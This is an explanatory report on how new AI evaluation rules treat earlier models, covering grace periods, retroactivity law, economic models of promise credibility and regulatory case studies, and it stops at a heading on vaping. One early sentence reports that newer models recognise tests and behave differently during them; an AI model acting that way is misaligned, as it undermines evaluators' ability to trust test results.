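# Assurances about how new AI rules treat earlier models: when they can be relied on and how they are checked

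## What is being promised when the rules for testing AI models change?

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. At first they followed only their own rules for this testing, but governments have begun to write some of these duties into law. An evaluation rule, whether legal or self-imposed, sets out how a developer must test a model and what must follow from the result.

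Evaluation rules change often. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated their own rules during 2025. Tests also become less useful over time, because a standard test no longer separates models well once many score near the top, and newer models increasingly recognise a test and behave differently during it. Legislators have also amended the European Union's AI Act since it came into force in August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* page already lists a ninth banned practice, which a later amendment added with effect from December 2026.

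Each change in the testing rules raises the questions of whether a developer must retest last year's model, and whether a firm that has spent months training a model under the old rules may finish and sell it under them. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, so a developer has good reason to want the answers before it starts. The public is affected too, because older models stay in use and an exemption can leave them with older safeguards. Governments and developers therefore give assurances, which are statements about how new rules will treat earlier training runs, models or deployments.

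### How a model comes into use

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. Bengio and colleagues describe the stages of developing one. The training run uses the most computation, especially during pre-training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. To make a product, the developer combines the model with other parts, such as a chat interface, content filters and web access, to form a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several models.

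Deployment means putting a system into use, but definitions of it differ. Bengio and colleagues include use by the developer's own staff. SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, is narrower. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding third parties who receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. The EU's equivalent is "placing on the market", which happens when a provider first makes a model or system available in the Union.

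It is unclear whether the AI Act's duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out both sides. An explanatory passage in the Act ties the duties to placing a model on the market and excludes models used before then only for research, development and prototyping, but a broad reading of "placing on the market" could still include internal use. This matters because the models that companies use internally are often their most capable at any given time.

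Developers also keep changing a model after release, usually by training it further on new data, which avoids repeating pre-training. A model therefore has several dates: the day its training began, the day staff first used it, the day customers could first buy access, and the day of each later update. A rule-maker can choose any of these to determine which rules apply to the model.

Developers set out their own rules in safety frameworks, published documents that describe how a company tests its models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers voluntarily committed to publishing one. In most frameworks, the developer pledges to take certain steps if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become due. A typical threshold is the ability to give meaningful help to a novice who wants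 to make a biological or chemical weapon, and the steps may include tighter security and real-time monitoring. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed such a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. If one of them later raises the threshold, it may be free to remove those safeguards even though the model has not changed, unless it has said what happens to earlier models.

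### Old models and new rules

The cut-off date determines whether the old or the new rules apply. Rule-makers commonly soften it in two ways. Grandfathering keeps whatever existed before that date under the old rules, temporarily or permanently, and often on a condition. For example, an old power station may be exempt from a new pollution limit until its owner expands it. A grace period is a fixed time during which earlier models don't have to comply, or during which nobody punishes breaches. *Article 111* of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains both. It exempts older systems in sensitive uses such as hiring until they are significantly redesigned, and it gives older general-purpose models two extra years to comply.

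An introductory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the reasons for exempting earlier models: legal certainty, time for companies to adapt, and continuity for people who already use the systems. The exemption disadvantages newcomers, who must meet the stricter standard while older rivals do not. It also disadvantages anyone whom an old model can harm, because the model's abilities do not change at the cut-off date.

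A retroactive rule attaches new legal consequences to what people did before the rule existed. This definition follows the US Supreme Court's test in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994, text on FindLaw), a case about damages for workplace harassment. American courts presume that Congress did not mean a statute to be retroactive unless it made that intention clear. If it does so, Congress may legislate retroactively, apart from specific constitutional limits such as the one on criminal punishment. A statute is not retroactive merely because it upsets plans that people made under the old law. The Court gave the example of a new ban on gambling, which harms someone who has already begun to build a casino but governs only future conduct.

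Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the outcome but thought the test too loose. He would have applied a rule only where the activity it regulates happens after the rule takes effect. He criticized an earlier decision about a regulation that required housing authorities to give tenants the reasons for an eviction before starting it. The Court had applied the regulation to an eviction that began eighteen months before the regulation appeared, which Scalia called plainly retroactive. A duty to test a model before release would have the same defect if a regulator enforced it against a model already on sale.

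### Who gives assurances, and in what form

Governments give some assurances to developers, usually about exemptions or extra time. Developers give others to governments or the public, about the tests and safeguards their models will get. For example, more than two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by December 2025, thereby making commitments to the authorities that supervise them. In both cases, the form of an assurance largely determines who can undo it and how visible that would be.

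A statute is the hardest assurance to undo, because only the legislature can change it, and it has to do so in public. Guidance is an authority's published interpretation of the law. It is not itself law, and the authority can withdraw it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties in question began. They explain to companies how the Commission interprets terms that the Act leaves open.

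Informal statements carry the least weight, though they are often the clearest. In July 2025, when companies and several EU countries were pressing for a delay to the AI Act, the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) dates the remark to 4 July, and the European Commission's transcript gives his reason, that the deadlines were set in a legal text. The statement held for general-purpose models, whose duties began on 2 August 2025, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) confirms. It did not hold for high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed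 their duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also gave systems already on the market a grace period, until 2 December 2026, to put machine-readable marks on what they generate. Regnier had described the law correctly, but a spokesperson cannot stop legislators from changing it.

A voluntary framework binds a developer only as far as the developer chooses, since the developer can rewrite it. Outsiders need to look for material changes, which alter what a commitment covers, when it applies, how strongly it binds or what follows from it. SB 53 has narrowed the largest developers' freedom to depart from or change their frameworks. They must now comply with the framework they publish, and they may still modify it, but must post any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days.

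The remaining form of promise is a contract. A customer who has built a product on one version of a model may want a binding promise that the version will stay available and unchanged for a set time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which examines how providers replace and retire models, treats contracts as the market's way of regulating a model's lifecycle, alongside law, providers' own documentation and technical records of which model answered. A contract is a much stronger assurance than a blog post because a court can enforce it, but it protects only the parties, and outsiders can seldom read it.

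### One model under three rules

In this invented example, whether a rule covers a model depends on which event is compared with the cut-off date. A developer starts the main training run of a model on 10 March 2025, releases the model on 15 July 2025, and ships a large update on 12 February 2026 after months of extra training. A new evaluation rule has a cut-off date of 1 June 2025. An outside laboratory must test whether each model the rule covers gives novices useful help with biological weapons, and the developer must add safeguards if the model does. In May 2025 the regulator told the industry that the rule would leave existing models alone.

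| Event that decides | Version of July 2025 | Version of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Old rules | Old rules, if the update counts as the same model |
| Release | New rules | New rules |
| Modification after release | Old rules | New rules, if the update is large enough |

If the start of training decides which rules apply, the developer knows them from the first day. Later updates are harder to handle. The Commission's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, define a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run and treat the provider's later development as part of the same model. The EU's cut-off is still the date a model is placed on the market. But if a regulator combined the guidelines' definition with a start-of-training rule, a developer could keep one model under the old rules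 for years while making it steadily more capable through post-training, which is a growing source of new capability.

Some duties can be met only before training begins. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, would have required developers to put safety protocols in place before they started training, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. A developer could not meet such a duty for a run already under way on the cut-off date, so the legislature would have to exempt the run, order the developer to stop it, or accept a substitute.

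If the release date decides which rules apply, the developer in the example is nearly three months into training when the rules change. On Scalia's approach the new rule is still not retroactive, because it regulates release, and release happens in July. The developer is in the same position as the casino builder. The definition of release can matter here too. If the rule counted internal use as release, and the company's engineers had been using an early version of the model since May, the model would fall under the old rules.

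If new rules cover an earlier model only once it has been modified, someone has to decide how large an update must be to count. SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model, and large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they judge when a model has changed that much. These developers therefore have much of the control over when they must publish a new report.

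The result also depends on the cut-off date. If the date were 1 October 2025, the July version would fall outside the new rule whether coverage depended on the start of training or on release, and only the update could bring the model under it. If the date stayed at 1 June, coverage depended on release, and there were a one-year grace period, the July version would need no outside test until June 2026, after more than ten months of public use. Testing an already released model again, under new rules or with new methods, is called re-evaluation.

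The regulator's assurance about "existing models" could be read in two ways without either side being dishonest. A developer with a half-trained model in May 2025 could have taken the phrase to include it, while the regulator could have meant only models on sale. Whichever reading is applied, the other side is going to feel cheated.

### What a checker has to establish

To check whether an assurance held, a reviewer has to establish what was promised at the time, what the model's history is, and whether conduct matched the promise.

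To check a promise, the checker needs its exact wording, the date of that wording, who made it, and any exceptions. A current web page is poor evidence of last year's wording. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, found that material changes to triggers and thresholds went undisclosed in 18 per cent of cases on a lenient count and 60 per cent on a strict one.

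The model's history means the dates of training, first internal use, release and each update, and sometimes the amount of computation. The developer holds most of this information. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts later fine-tuning along with the original run, so a model that used 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in initial training and 0.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> in updates passes the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

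Conduct is whether the government or the developer then enforced the rule, ran the test or kept the safeguard in place. Bengio and colleagues report that outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standard external audit exists.

A small real case has all three parts, though it concerns retiring models rather than testing them. Some providers state how much notice they will give before they shut down an older model. *Auditing a Moving Target* could compare policy with practice for two models, and both got less notice than the policies state. Mistral gave three months' notice instead of six for mistral-large-2411. OpenAI also gave three months, announcing on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down a version of GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance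 reasons, but the company gave no reason. An outsider who knows the exact wording and dates therefore still cannot tell whether OpenAI broke its promise or used the exception.

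## Why would such a promise be broken, and what makes one believable?

A government or company may break an assurance it gave sincerely, because once other people have acted on the promise, the reason for keeping it can disappear. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that it affects even a government that wants only the public good and knows what its policies will do. If such a government picks the best available policy at each point, given what has already happened, it can end up with worse results than if it had bound itself to a rule.

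One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and it could discourage building by refusing to put up dams. But people expect the government to protect houses once they exist, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams. With patents, the government is tempted to withdraw protection it promised. The promise of a temporary monopoly encourages inventors, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it.

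The proof uses two periods. Let x<sub>1</sub> be what people do in the first period and π<sub>2</sub> the government's policy in the second. A government that chooses π<sub>2</sub> only when the second period arrives treats x<sub>1</sub> as fixed. A government that plans ahead also counts the effect of the expected π<sub>2</sub> on x<sub>1</sub>, multiplied by the effect of x<sub>1</sub> on social welfare, both directly and through what people do later. The two governments choose the same policy only if that product is zero. That is unlikely in AI, where x<sub>1</sub> includes the decision to pay for a costly training run.

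Suppose a regulator wants developers to keep working while it prepares new rules, so it promises that models already on sale when the rules take effect will be exempt from outside testing for two years. A developer relies on the promise and releases a model. The developer has already spent the money, so the model will probably stay on sale even if the regulator withdraws the exemption. Requiring the test would then protect the public and appear to do little harm, but the next developer would have less reason to believe the regulator.

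Developers face the same problem with their safety frameworks. A pledge to add safeguards at a capability threshold is easy to make while no model is near the threshold. When a model reaches it, the safeguards may delay a release while a rival is already selling something similar. A warning that there will be no grace period, like the Commission spokesperson's in July 2025, has the same weakness as the promise in the flood plain example. If enough companies fail to prepare, a delay starts to look like the sensible policy.

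Kydland and Prescott argue that the problem arises because "there is no mechanism to induce future policymakers" to consider how their choices affect what people did earlier. They stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since their policymaker considers the whole future. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it does not require a conflict of interest.

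### Should the rules spare earlier models at all?

Governments are more tempted to withdraw an exemption if it was a poor idea to begin with, and legal economists disagree about how often exemptions are poor ideas. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that a change in the law resembles any other business risk. Governments normally leave firms to bear or insure against such risks, and Kaplow thought doing the same with legal change seemed more efficient than offering relief.

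Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, applies this to products that may turn out to be dangerous. A firm that expects an exemption or compensation when regulators discover the danger will produce too much, just as people overbuild beside rivers if they expect the state to pay for flood damage. If the danger was there all along, Kaplow would sometimes go further and make the firm pay for harm it caused before the rule existed, which would give firms a reason to look for hazards early. On that reasoning, a developer should answer for what its model could do from the day of release, even if the regulator found out later. This would not apply if the model became dangerous only because circumstances changed.

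Developers may reply that they relied on the old rules. Kaplow considers this argument circular, because what firms can reasonably expect depends on how governments usually treat them. If governments never exempted anyone, no firm could reasonably expect an exemption. However, Kaplow's main argument assumes the new rule is a good one. If the rule is a mistake, an exemption limits the damage.

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, argues for exemptions with the example of a firm that has already bought a safety device, which holds the risk of a $700,000 accident at 7 per cent. A better device would cost $20,000 and cut the risk to 5 per cent. Keeping the old device leaves an expected harm of $49,000. Replacing it costs $20,000 and leaves an expected harm of $35,000, for a total of $55,000. The firm should therefore keep the old device, even though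 a new firm should buy the better one. But regulators might learn that an accident would do $900,000 of harm, and that the best device for that harm costs $22,000 and cuts the risk to 4 per cent. The exemption should then end, because keeping the old device would leave an expected harm of $63,000, while replacing it would bring the total to $58,000.

This argument covers only durable precautions, which go on reducing risk after the firm has paid for them. Inspecting a tank for leaks is not durable, because the firm has to pay for every inspection. In AI, removing dangerous material from the pre-training data is durable, and a developer that skipped it may have to retrain the model. Testing a model and monitoring its users are more like inspecting the tank. Shavell's argument therefore gives fairly strong support for exempting older models from rules about training, but much weaker support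 for exempting them from tests. The distinction isn't exact, since Shavell also counts staff training and established procedures as durable.

The case for an exemption also depends on whether the firm was already taking some precaution. If it was taking none, a new precaution brings its full benefit, and only the cost of adding it to an existing product can justify an exemption. This applies to an old model that was never tested for a given danger, and testing a model normally doesn't require rebuilding it.

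Shavell attributes much of his disagreement with Kaplow to the kind of law involved. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes will compare old and new precautions itself, and an exemption would only weaken its incentives. If a regulator prescribes the precautions, it has to make that comparison and should sometimes let firms keep the old ones. Evaluation rules prescribe what developers must do, so Shavell's analysis seems to fit them better, although regulators will often lack the cost figures needed for the comparison.

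Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, argues that firms mostly cannot buy insurance against legal change, because one new law causes losses to many policyholders at once. This favours softening the change. Kaplow notes that the argument is weaker for large companies, whose many shareholders can spread the risk by holding other investments.

### The rush before a cut-off date

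Any exemption for earlier conduct rewards firms for acting earlier. Shavell describes a firm that would have entered a harmful activity later but enters now to gain the exemption. Kaplow makes a similar point about grace periods, which can lead firms to invest sooner to qualify for the old treatment.

Suppose new rules apply only to models released on or after 1 August, and complying would cost a developer $20 million over the life of a model it plans to release in September. The developer gains by releasing in July instead if hurrying costs less than $20 million. The cheapest way to hurry may be for the developer to shorten its safety testing, in which case the exemption for earlier models would make the model less safe than if there were no new rule.

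A legislature can reduce the rush by setting a cut-off date that has already passed when the public learns of the rule. Shavell quotes a Massachusetts zoning law protecting buildings that lawfully existed before the first public notice of the hearing on a new rule. An owner who reads the notice is too late to gain protection by starting to build. But a developer who began training in good faith before the notice may lose its protection.

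A similar problem appears if a large enough modification ends an exemption. In Shavell's model, firms cluster just below the limit and give up worthwhile improvements. An AI developer could release several small updates instead of one large one, or leave an old model without a useful safety improvement because the change would bring the model under the new rules.

Kaplow also argues that delaying a rule for everyone is usually worse than exempting only existing investments, because a delay lets new investments escape the rule too. Applying part of a rule immediately is often better than delaying all of it, because the early steps in a reform tend to do the most good. For instance, a regulator might immediately require a short report on each older model and postpone the expensive outside tests.

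### When reputation is enough

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that a ruler can make promises believable by building a record of keeping them or by accepting constraints that prevent breaking them. They study royal borrowing in seventeenth-century England, where lenders had to ask what would stop the king from keeping their money.

A simple model shows when a good record is enough to make a promise believable. Suppose a government that keeps its word gains V each year, starting next year, because companies continue to invest and cooperate. If it breaks its word, it makes a one-time gain of G now, but nobody trusts it again. It values a benefit next year at a fraction d of the same benefit today. Keeping its word is therefore worth dV + d<sup>2</sup>V + d<sup>3</sup>V + … = dV/(1−d). The promise holds if this sum is at least G.

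With V = 2 and G = 10, the sum is 18 at d = 0.9, which exceeds G, so the government keeps its promise. At d = 0.8 the sum is 8, and the government breaks it. The sum equals G when d = G/(G+V), about 0.83 here, so a modest loss of patience can change the outcome.

Patience also depends on job security. A minister who values next year at 0.95 of this year, but has a 15 per cent chance of leaving office each year, acts as if d were about 0.81. The sum is then 8.4, and the promise fails. North and Weingast describe the same effect in kings at war, who discounted the future heavily when their survival was at stake. A developer that is running out of money could behave the same way. After a serious accident, a government may also suddenly have much more to gain by withdrawing an exemption.

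The model assumes that everyone notices a breach and agrees that it is one, and that trust then disappears for good. It also assumes that companies can punish the government by staying away, which a developer may be unwilling to do if the market is large. It treats a regulator who acts on new evidence of danger the same as one who acts to win votes.

### Constraints and penalties

When reputation is too weak to make a promise believable, institutions can help. After the revolution of 1688, the English Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements. Parliament represented people with wealth, who had reason to refuse, and judges became independent of the Crown. North and Weingast report that government borrowing rose more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697. Historians dispute how much the revolution changed. According to *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*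 (2012), critics hold that the most important reforms came earlier and that interest rates on government debt did not fall sharply afterwards.

Evidence from telephone companies also supports this. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many kinds of regulation could work if something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily, and that companies would not make long-term investments without that restraint. The restraint need not be constitutional, since investment jumped in Britain, which has no constitutional protection against regulatory discretion. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, credit the courts' tradition of upholding contracts, along with several weaker safeguards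 that reinforced each other.

Penalties are the usual constraint on a developer's promises to a regulator. Suppose a developer would save $20 million by skipping a test it promised to run, and the penalty for skipping it is $30 million. If the developer cares only about money, it will run the test when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is at least $20 million, so the chance must be at least two thirds. If the chance is one half, the expected penalty is only $15 million, and skipping the test is more profitable. If the penalty were below $20 million, even certain detection would not be enough to make the developer run the test.

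A penalty requires both detection and a ruling that the developer broke its promise. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the combined chance is 64 per cent, just short of the two thirds required. If exposure would also cost the developer $10 million in lost business, and outsiders are sure to believe the finding, the required chance falls to one half.

This model doesn't account for staff who would refuse to skip the test or for honest disagreement about what the promise required. It also treats the chance of detection as fixed, although the developer holds most of the evidence and can reduce that chance.

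### Conditions for a believable assurance

Taken together, the models and the studies of institutions suggest that an assurance about earlier models is credible to the extent that:

- its wording is specific about which models, duties and dates it covers, since people cannot punish a breach if they cannot agree that one has happened;
- outsiders can check the facts it depends on, such as the release date or whether a test took place, because otherwise the chance of detection is low;
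- whoever gives it has authority to bind successors, or at least to make reversal slow and public, so that it can outlast one minister or chief executive;
- an independent judge can decide whether the promise was kept, so that the party that made it does not rule on its own case;
- breaking it costs more than it gains, counting lost trust as well as penalties.

Some of these can partly make up for others. British courts compensated for the lack of constitutional protection, and a large penalty can offset a moderate chance of detection. Vague wording is harder to make up for, because it gives a judge nothing definite to apply. The constraints also depend on people wanting to use them. North and Weingast argue that a constitution lasts only if the main parties still have reason to respect it after making the bargain.

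### Room to change one's mind

A promise can also be too firm. *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*, a World Bank study of the same five countries, describes a tension between committing to stable rules and responding to changed circumstances. Levy and Spiller found that commitment may require inflexible regulation. That is a serious drawback in AI, where tests quickly become less useful and researchers may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release. Kaplow objects on democratic grounds that strong protection for earlier conduct lets a government prolong its policies after voters have rejected them.

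If a regulator promises an unconditional exemption and then learns that an old model is dangerous, it must either leave the public exposed or break its word. It can avoid this choice by stating in advance what evidence would end the exemption, much as Shavell's firm keeps its old device only until the known harm is large enough. For example, a regulator could exempt models released before 1 June 2025 from outside testing for two years, unless a laboratory shows that a particular model gives novices substantial help with biological weapons. Withdrawing the exemption for that model would then be consistent with the promise.

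The exception has to be narrow, because one that covers any "safety reason" would let the regulator withdraw the exemption whenever it liked, and developers would be right to give the promise little weight. The promise would be easier to believe if the regulator published its evidence and a court could review it. The review should probably come after the regulator has acted, since a dangerous model would otherwise stay in use while the court decided.

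## Have governments kept promises of this kind in other industries?

Governments have kept some promises to leave earlier investments under the old rules, including one in the United States that has lasted about half a century. They have broken others, and have seldom restored the old rules afterward. Investors who held a contract or could invoke a treaty have won compensation, usually many years later, while companies that relied on official guidance have fared much worse.

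Four disputes show the range of outcomes, but they can't show how often governments keep such promises, because a promise that nobody contests leaves no judgment to study.

| Industry | Promise and its form | What changed | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings banks, US | Contracts from the 1980s let buyers of failing banks count a paper asset as reserves | A 1989 law ended this | Supreme Court, 1996 | Damages, with the last case still open in 2015 |
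| Solar and wind power, Spain | A 2007 decree shielded existing plants from later tariff revisions | Cuts between 2010 and 2013 | Arbitrators, from 2016 | Awards in both directions, with over €2.3 billion unpaid in 2026 |
| Vaping, US | Guidance described the evidence that applicants would need | The agency rejected applications for lack of stronger evidence | Supreme Court, 2025 | No relief for the change in evidence |
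| Coal power, US | Clean Air Act rules exempted existing plants until their owners modified them | Owners and regulators disagreed about repairs | The environmental agency and the courts | The exemption lasted, and old plants ran for longer |

### What American law protects without a promise

A company with no promise can still rely on the presumption against retroactive laws. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Landgraf* when it refused damages for harassment that happened before Congress allowed such damages.

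The Supreme Court set a stricter rule for federal agencies in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988). In 1981 the health department changed the formula for reimbursing hospitals that treated elderly patients under Medicare. A court struck down the change because the department had not consulted the public first. In 1984 the department held the consultation, reissued the formula with effect from July 1981, and demanded more than $2 million back from seven hospitals. The justices ruled unanimously for the hospitals, holding that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it and cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress expressly grants that power.

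Neither rule protects a company's plans. Suppose a federal agency begins to require a safety test in 2026. Under *Bowen*, it could not punish a developer for releasing an untested model in 2025 unless Congress had expressly allowed that. But it could probably still require the test as a condition of selling the model in 2027, so a developer that wants protection from that requirement needs a promise.

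### Savings banks: a contract that paid out late

In the early 1980s many American savings banks were insolvent because they had made long-term home loans at low fixed rates and now had to pay depositors more than the loans earned. A federal fund insured the deposits but could not afford to close every insolvent bank, so the regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, encouraged healthier firms to take over the failing ones. The Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) counts more than 300 such mergers between 1980 and 1986, compared with 48 liquidations.

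The regulator had little cash to offer buyers, so it offered them favourable accounting. Banks must hold reserves in proportion to their assets, and a firm that took on a failing bank's debts would usually have fallen below the minimum immediately. When one company pays more for another than its identifiable assets are worth, accountants record the difference as an asset called goodwill. In these mergers, the goodwill was essentially the amount by which the failing bank's debts exceeded its assets. The Bank Board let buyers count it towards their required reserves and write it off over up to 40 years.

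Glendale Federal, a California savings bank, took over a Florida bank in 1981 whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. Closing the Florida bank would have cost the insurance fund roughly $800 million. Glendale's own net worth was $277 million, so the merger would have left it insolvent by about $460 million if goodwill had not counted as an asset.

The accounting also made buyers look more profitable than they were. They could record gains on the failing bank's undervalued loans over about seven years, much faster than they wrote off the goodwill. If the gains and the goodwill were each $700 million, and the goodwill was written off over 40 years, a buyer would record $100 million in gains and $17.5 million in write-offs a year, for a paper profit of $82.5 million. After seven years the gains would run out, but the write-offs would continue for another 33.

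By 1988 the insurance fund was itself insolvent by more than $50 billion. In 1989 Congress barred savings banks from counting goodwill towards their core reserves, apart from a partial allowance that ended by 1995. Even with this grace period, more than 500 savings banks reported failing at least one of the new requirements. Regulators seized and liquidated two of the three banks whose cases reached the Supreme Court. The third, Glendale, survived only by raising private capital.

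The government argued that its documents had merely described the policy of the day, which the Court found implausible. Glendale's main agreement had no clause on goodwill, but it made the Board's resolutions and letters of the same date part of the bargain, and the Board's resolution referred to a memorandum that allowed the accounting. The Court also thought that Glendale would have been irrational to stake its existence, without a commitment, on a policy that regulators often changed. The wording mattered a great deal, though. In an earlier case about another savings bank, an appeals court had found that the government expressly reserved the right to change the requirements without owing the buyer anything.

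Justice David Souter, writing for four justices, read the contracts as a promise to bear the loss if the law changed. The Bank Board had no power to promise that Congress would leave the law alone. Souter borrowed an example from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, in which someone who promises that it will rain tomorrow takes the risk of a dry day. Congress could therefore change the rules, but the government then owed damages. Justice Scalia and two others reached the same result on a different ground, that the regulators had unmistakably promised to treat the banks in a particular way in future. Two justices dissented.

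Murphy (2001), in *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand*, counted 120 similar cases with total claims of $20 billion to $30 billion. Five years after the Supreme Court found the government liable, courts had dismissed nine, the government had settled six, and the rest were still open. A trial court had urged the government to discuss settlements, but the government insisted that the facts differed from case to case.

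Glendale's claim shows why the cases took so long. The trial court awarded it $909 million, and an appeals court vacated the award in 2001. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* explains that the courts rejected Glendale's claim for lost profits as too speculative. The appeals court also rejected its claim for the money the government had supposedly saved on the Florida bank, partly because interest rates fell and the feared losses never came. Glendale kept $381 million, most of it for the higher cost of borrowing after it fell below the reserve requirement. That award became final on appeal in 2004, 15 years after the law that broke the promise.

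The Department of Justice's *FY 2011 Performance Budget* (2010) reports that 12 of the original 122 cases were still open in early 2010. The deposit insurer had reimbursed the department more than $150 million for work on these cases between 2003 and 2009. Jones Day's *Anchor obtains additional damages stemming from savings and loan crisis of 1980's* (2015), a note by the winning law firm, describes the case of the firm's client, a bank, as the last one remaining. The bank was awarded $419.6 million in total.

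The assurances to the savings banks met several of the conditions that make such promises believable. The wording was specific, the regulator had legal authority to promise compensation, and independent judges decided whether the government had broken its word. Congress still ended the promised accounting treatment, though these conditions helped many of the banks get money afterward. Souter's opinion cites the debates in Congress as evidence that members expected the law to affect these agreements. Ending the treatment brought a large, immediate gain, while any compensation was uncertain and years away, so the prospect of paying it was probably too weak to deter Congress.

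An AI developer would rarely be in Glendale's position. Glendale received its promise in exchange for taking on debts that the government might otherwise have had to cover. A regulator that announces an exemption for existing models usually gets nothing specific in return, so a court would be more likely to treat the announcement as a statement of policy than as a contract. Damages would also be hard to prove, because the profits a developer loses when it has to withdraw a model early are at least as speculative as a bank's. And a contract between a regulator and a developer would do little for the public if the developer broke it.

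### Spanish solar and wind power: a decree, a treaty and unpaid awards

Spain made its promise in a decree, which a government can replace without the other side's consent. Royal Decree 661/2007 guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed price or a premium above the market price. The government planned to revise the rates in 2010 and every four years after that. Article 44 grandfathered plants that came into service before January 2012, so the 2010 revision would not affect them.

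The subsidies became expensive, and from 2010 the government cut them for existing plants as well. It first limited the number of hours a year for which a solar plant could earn the guaranteed price. In 2013 it replaced the scheme with payments that would give a standard plant what the government considered a reasonable return. The government could argue that Article 44 covered only the periodic revision of rates, not a limit on hours or a new scheme.

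Investors turned to the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign investors claim compensation from a state through arbitration. More than 50 arbitrations followed, according to Jenner & Block's *European Commission Decision at Odds with International Arbitration Practice*.

Spain won *Charanne v. Spain* in January 2016. Two shareholders in a solar company had challenged only the 2010 measures. Most of the tribunal decided that a decree addressed to a whole industry was not a specific commitment to particular investors. Without one, investors could not expect the rules to stay frozen, but they could expect changes to be reasonable and proportionate. The tribunal thought the 2010 cuts met that standard.

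Antin Infrastructure, an investor in Spanish solar thermal plants, won its case in 2018. Its complaint also covered the later measures, and its tribunal found that Spain had removed the essential features of the scheme on which the investment relied. The outcomes seem to have differed largely because of the size of the change, since a state has more room to adjust a scheme than to abolish it for existing plants. The tribunals also had different members and were not bound by each other's decisions, so an investor could not have been sure of either result in advance.

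EU law may also prevent Spain from paying Antin. IISD's *EU State Aid Decision* puts the award at €101 million. In March 2025 the European Commission ruled that paying it would be unlawful state aid, meaning public support to a company in breach of EU competition rules. The Commission instructed Spain not to pay and to make sure that nobody enforces the award by other means, and reminded national judges that they have to help (*Commission finds that arbitration award ordering Spain to pay compensation*, 2025). The full ruling is *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1235* (2025).

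The Commission had already turned to state aid law in 2015 to stop payment of the *Micula* award, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *A New Chapter in the EU's Battle Against Intra-EU Arbitration* (2025). Separately, Jenner & Block explains that EU courts refuse to enforce awards that investors from one EU country win against another EU country, because arbitrators would be deciding questions that belong to EU courts. That objection does not apply to the Japanese claimants against Spain. The state aid argument might, because it concerns the payment and not the investor's nationality.

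Investors have responded by using courts outside Spain to look for assets linked to the Spanish state. *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (Euro Weekly News, May 2026) put the unpaid awards at more than €2.3 billion, including interest and legal costs.

An independent judge is not enough if nobody can enforce the ruling. The Spanish investors had a written promise with a clear date, and some had won a ruling, but one public authority had made the promise and another forbade payment of the compensation. Specific wording was not always enough either. Article 44 stated precisely which plants it covered, but the *Charanne* tribunal gave it little weight because the government had addressed it to everyone, not to the claimants in particular.

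Exemptions in AI laws, like the energy subsidies, are general rules, so a developer cannot assume that a precise cut-off date is a commitment to it personally. A developer would also find it harder than a solar investor to convince arbitrators that the government had destroyed the basis of its investment. A solar plant earns nearly all its income from selling electricity over several decades, and the 2007 scheme fixed the price. A developer that loses an exemption has to pay for tests or safeguards but can usually go on selling the model.

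### Vaping: guidance that promised less than applicants thought

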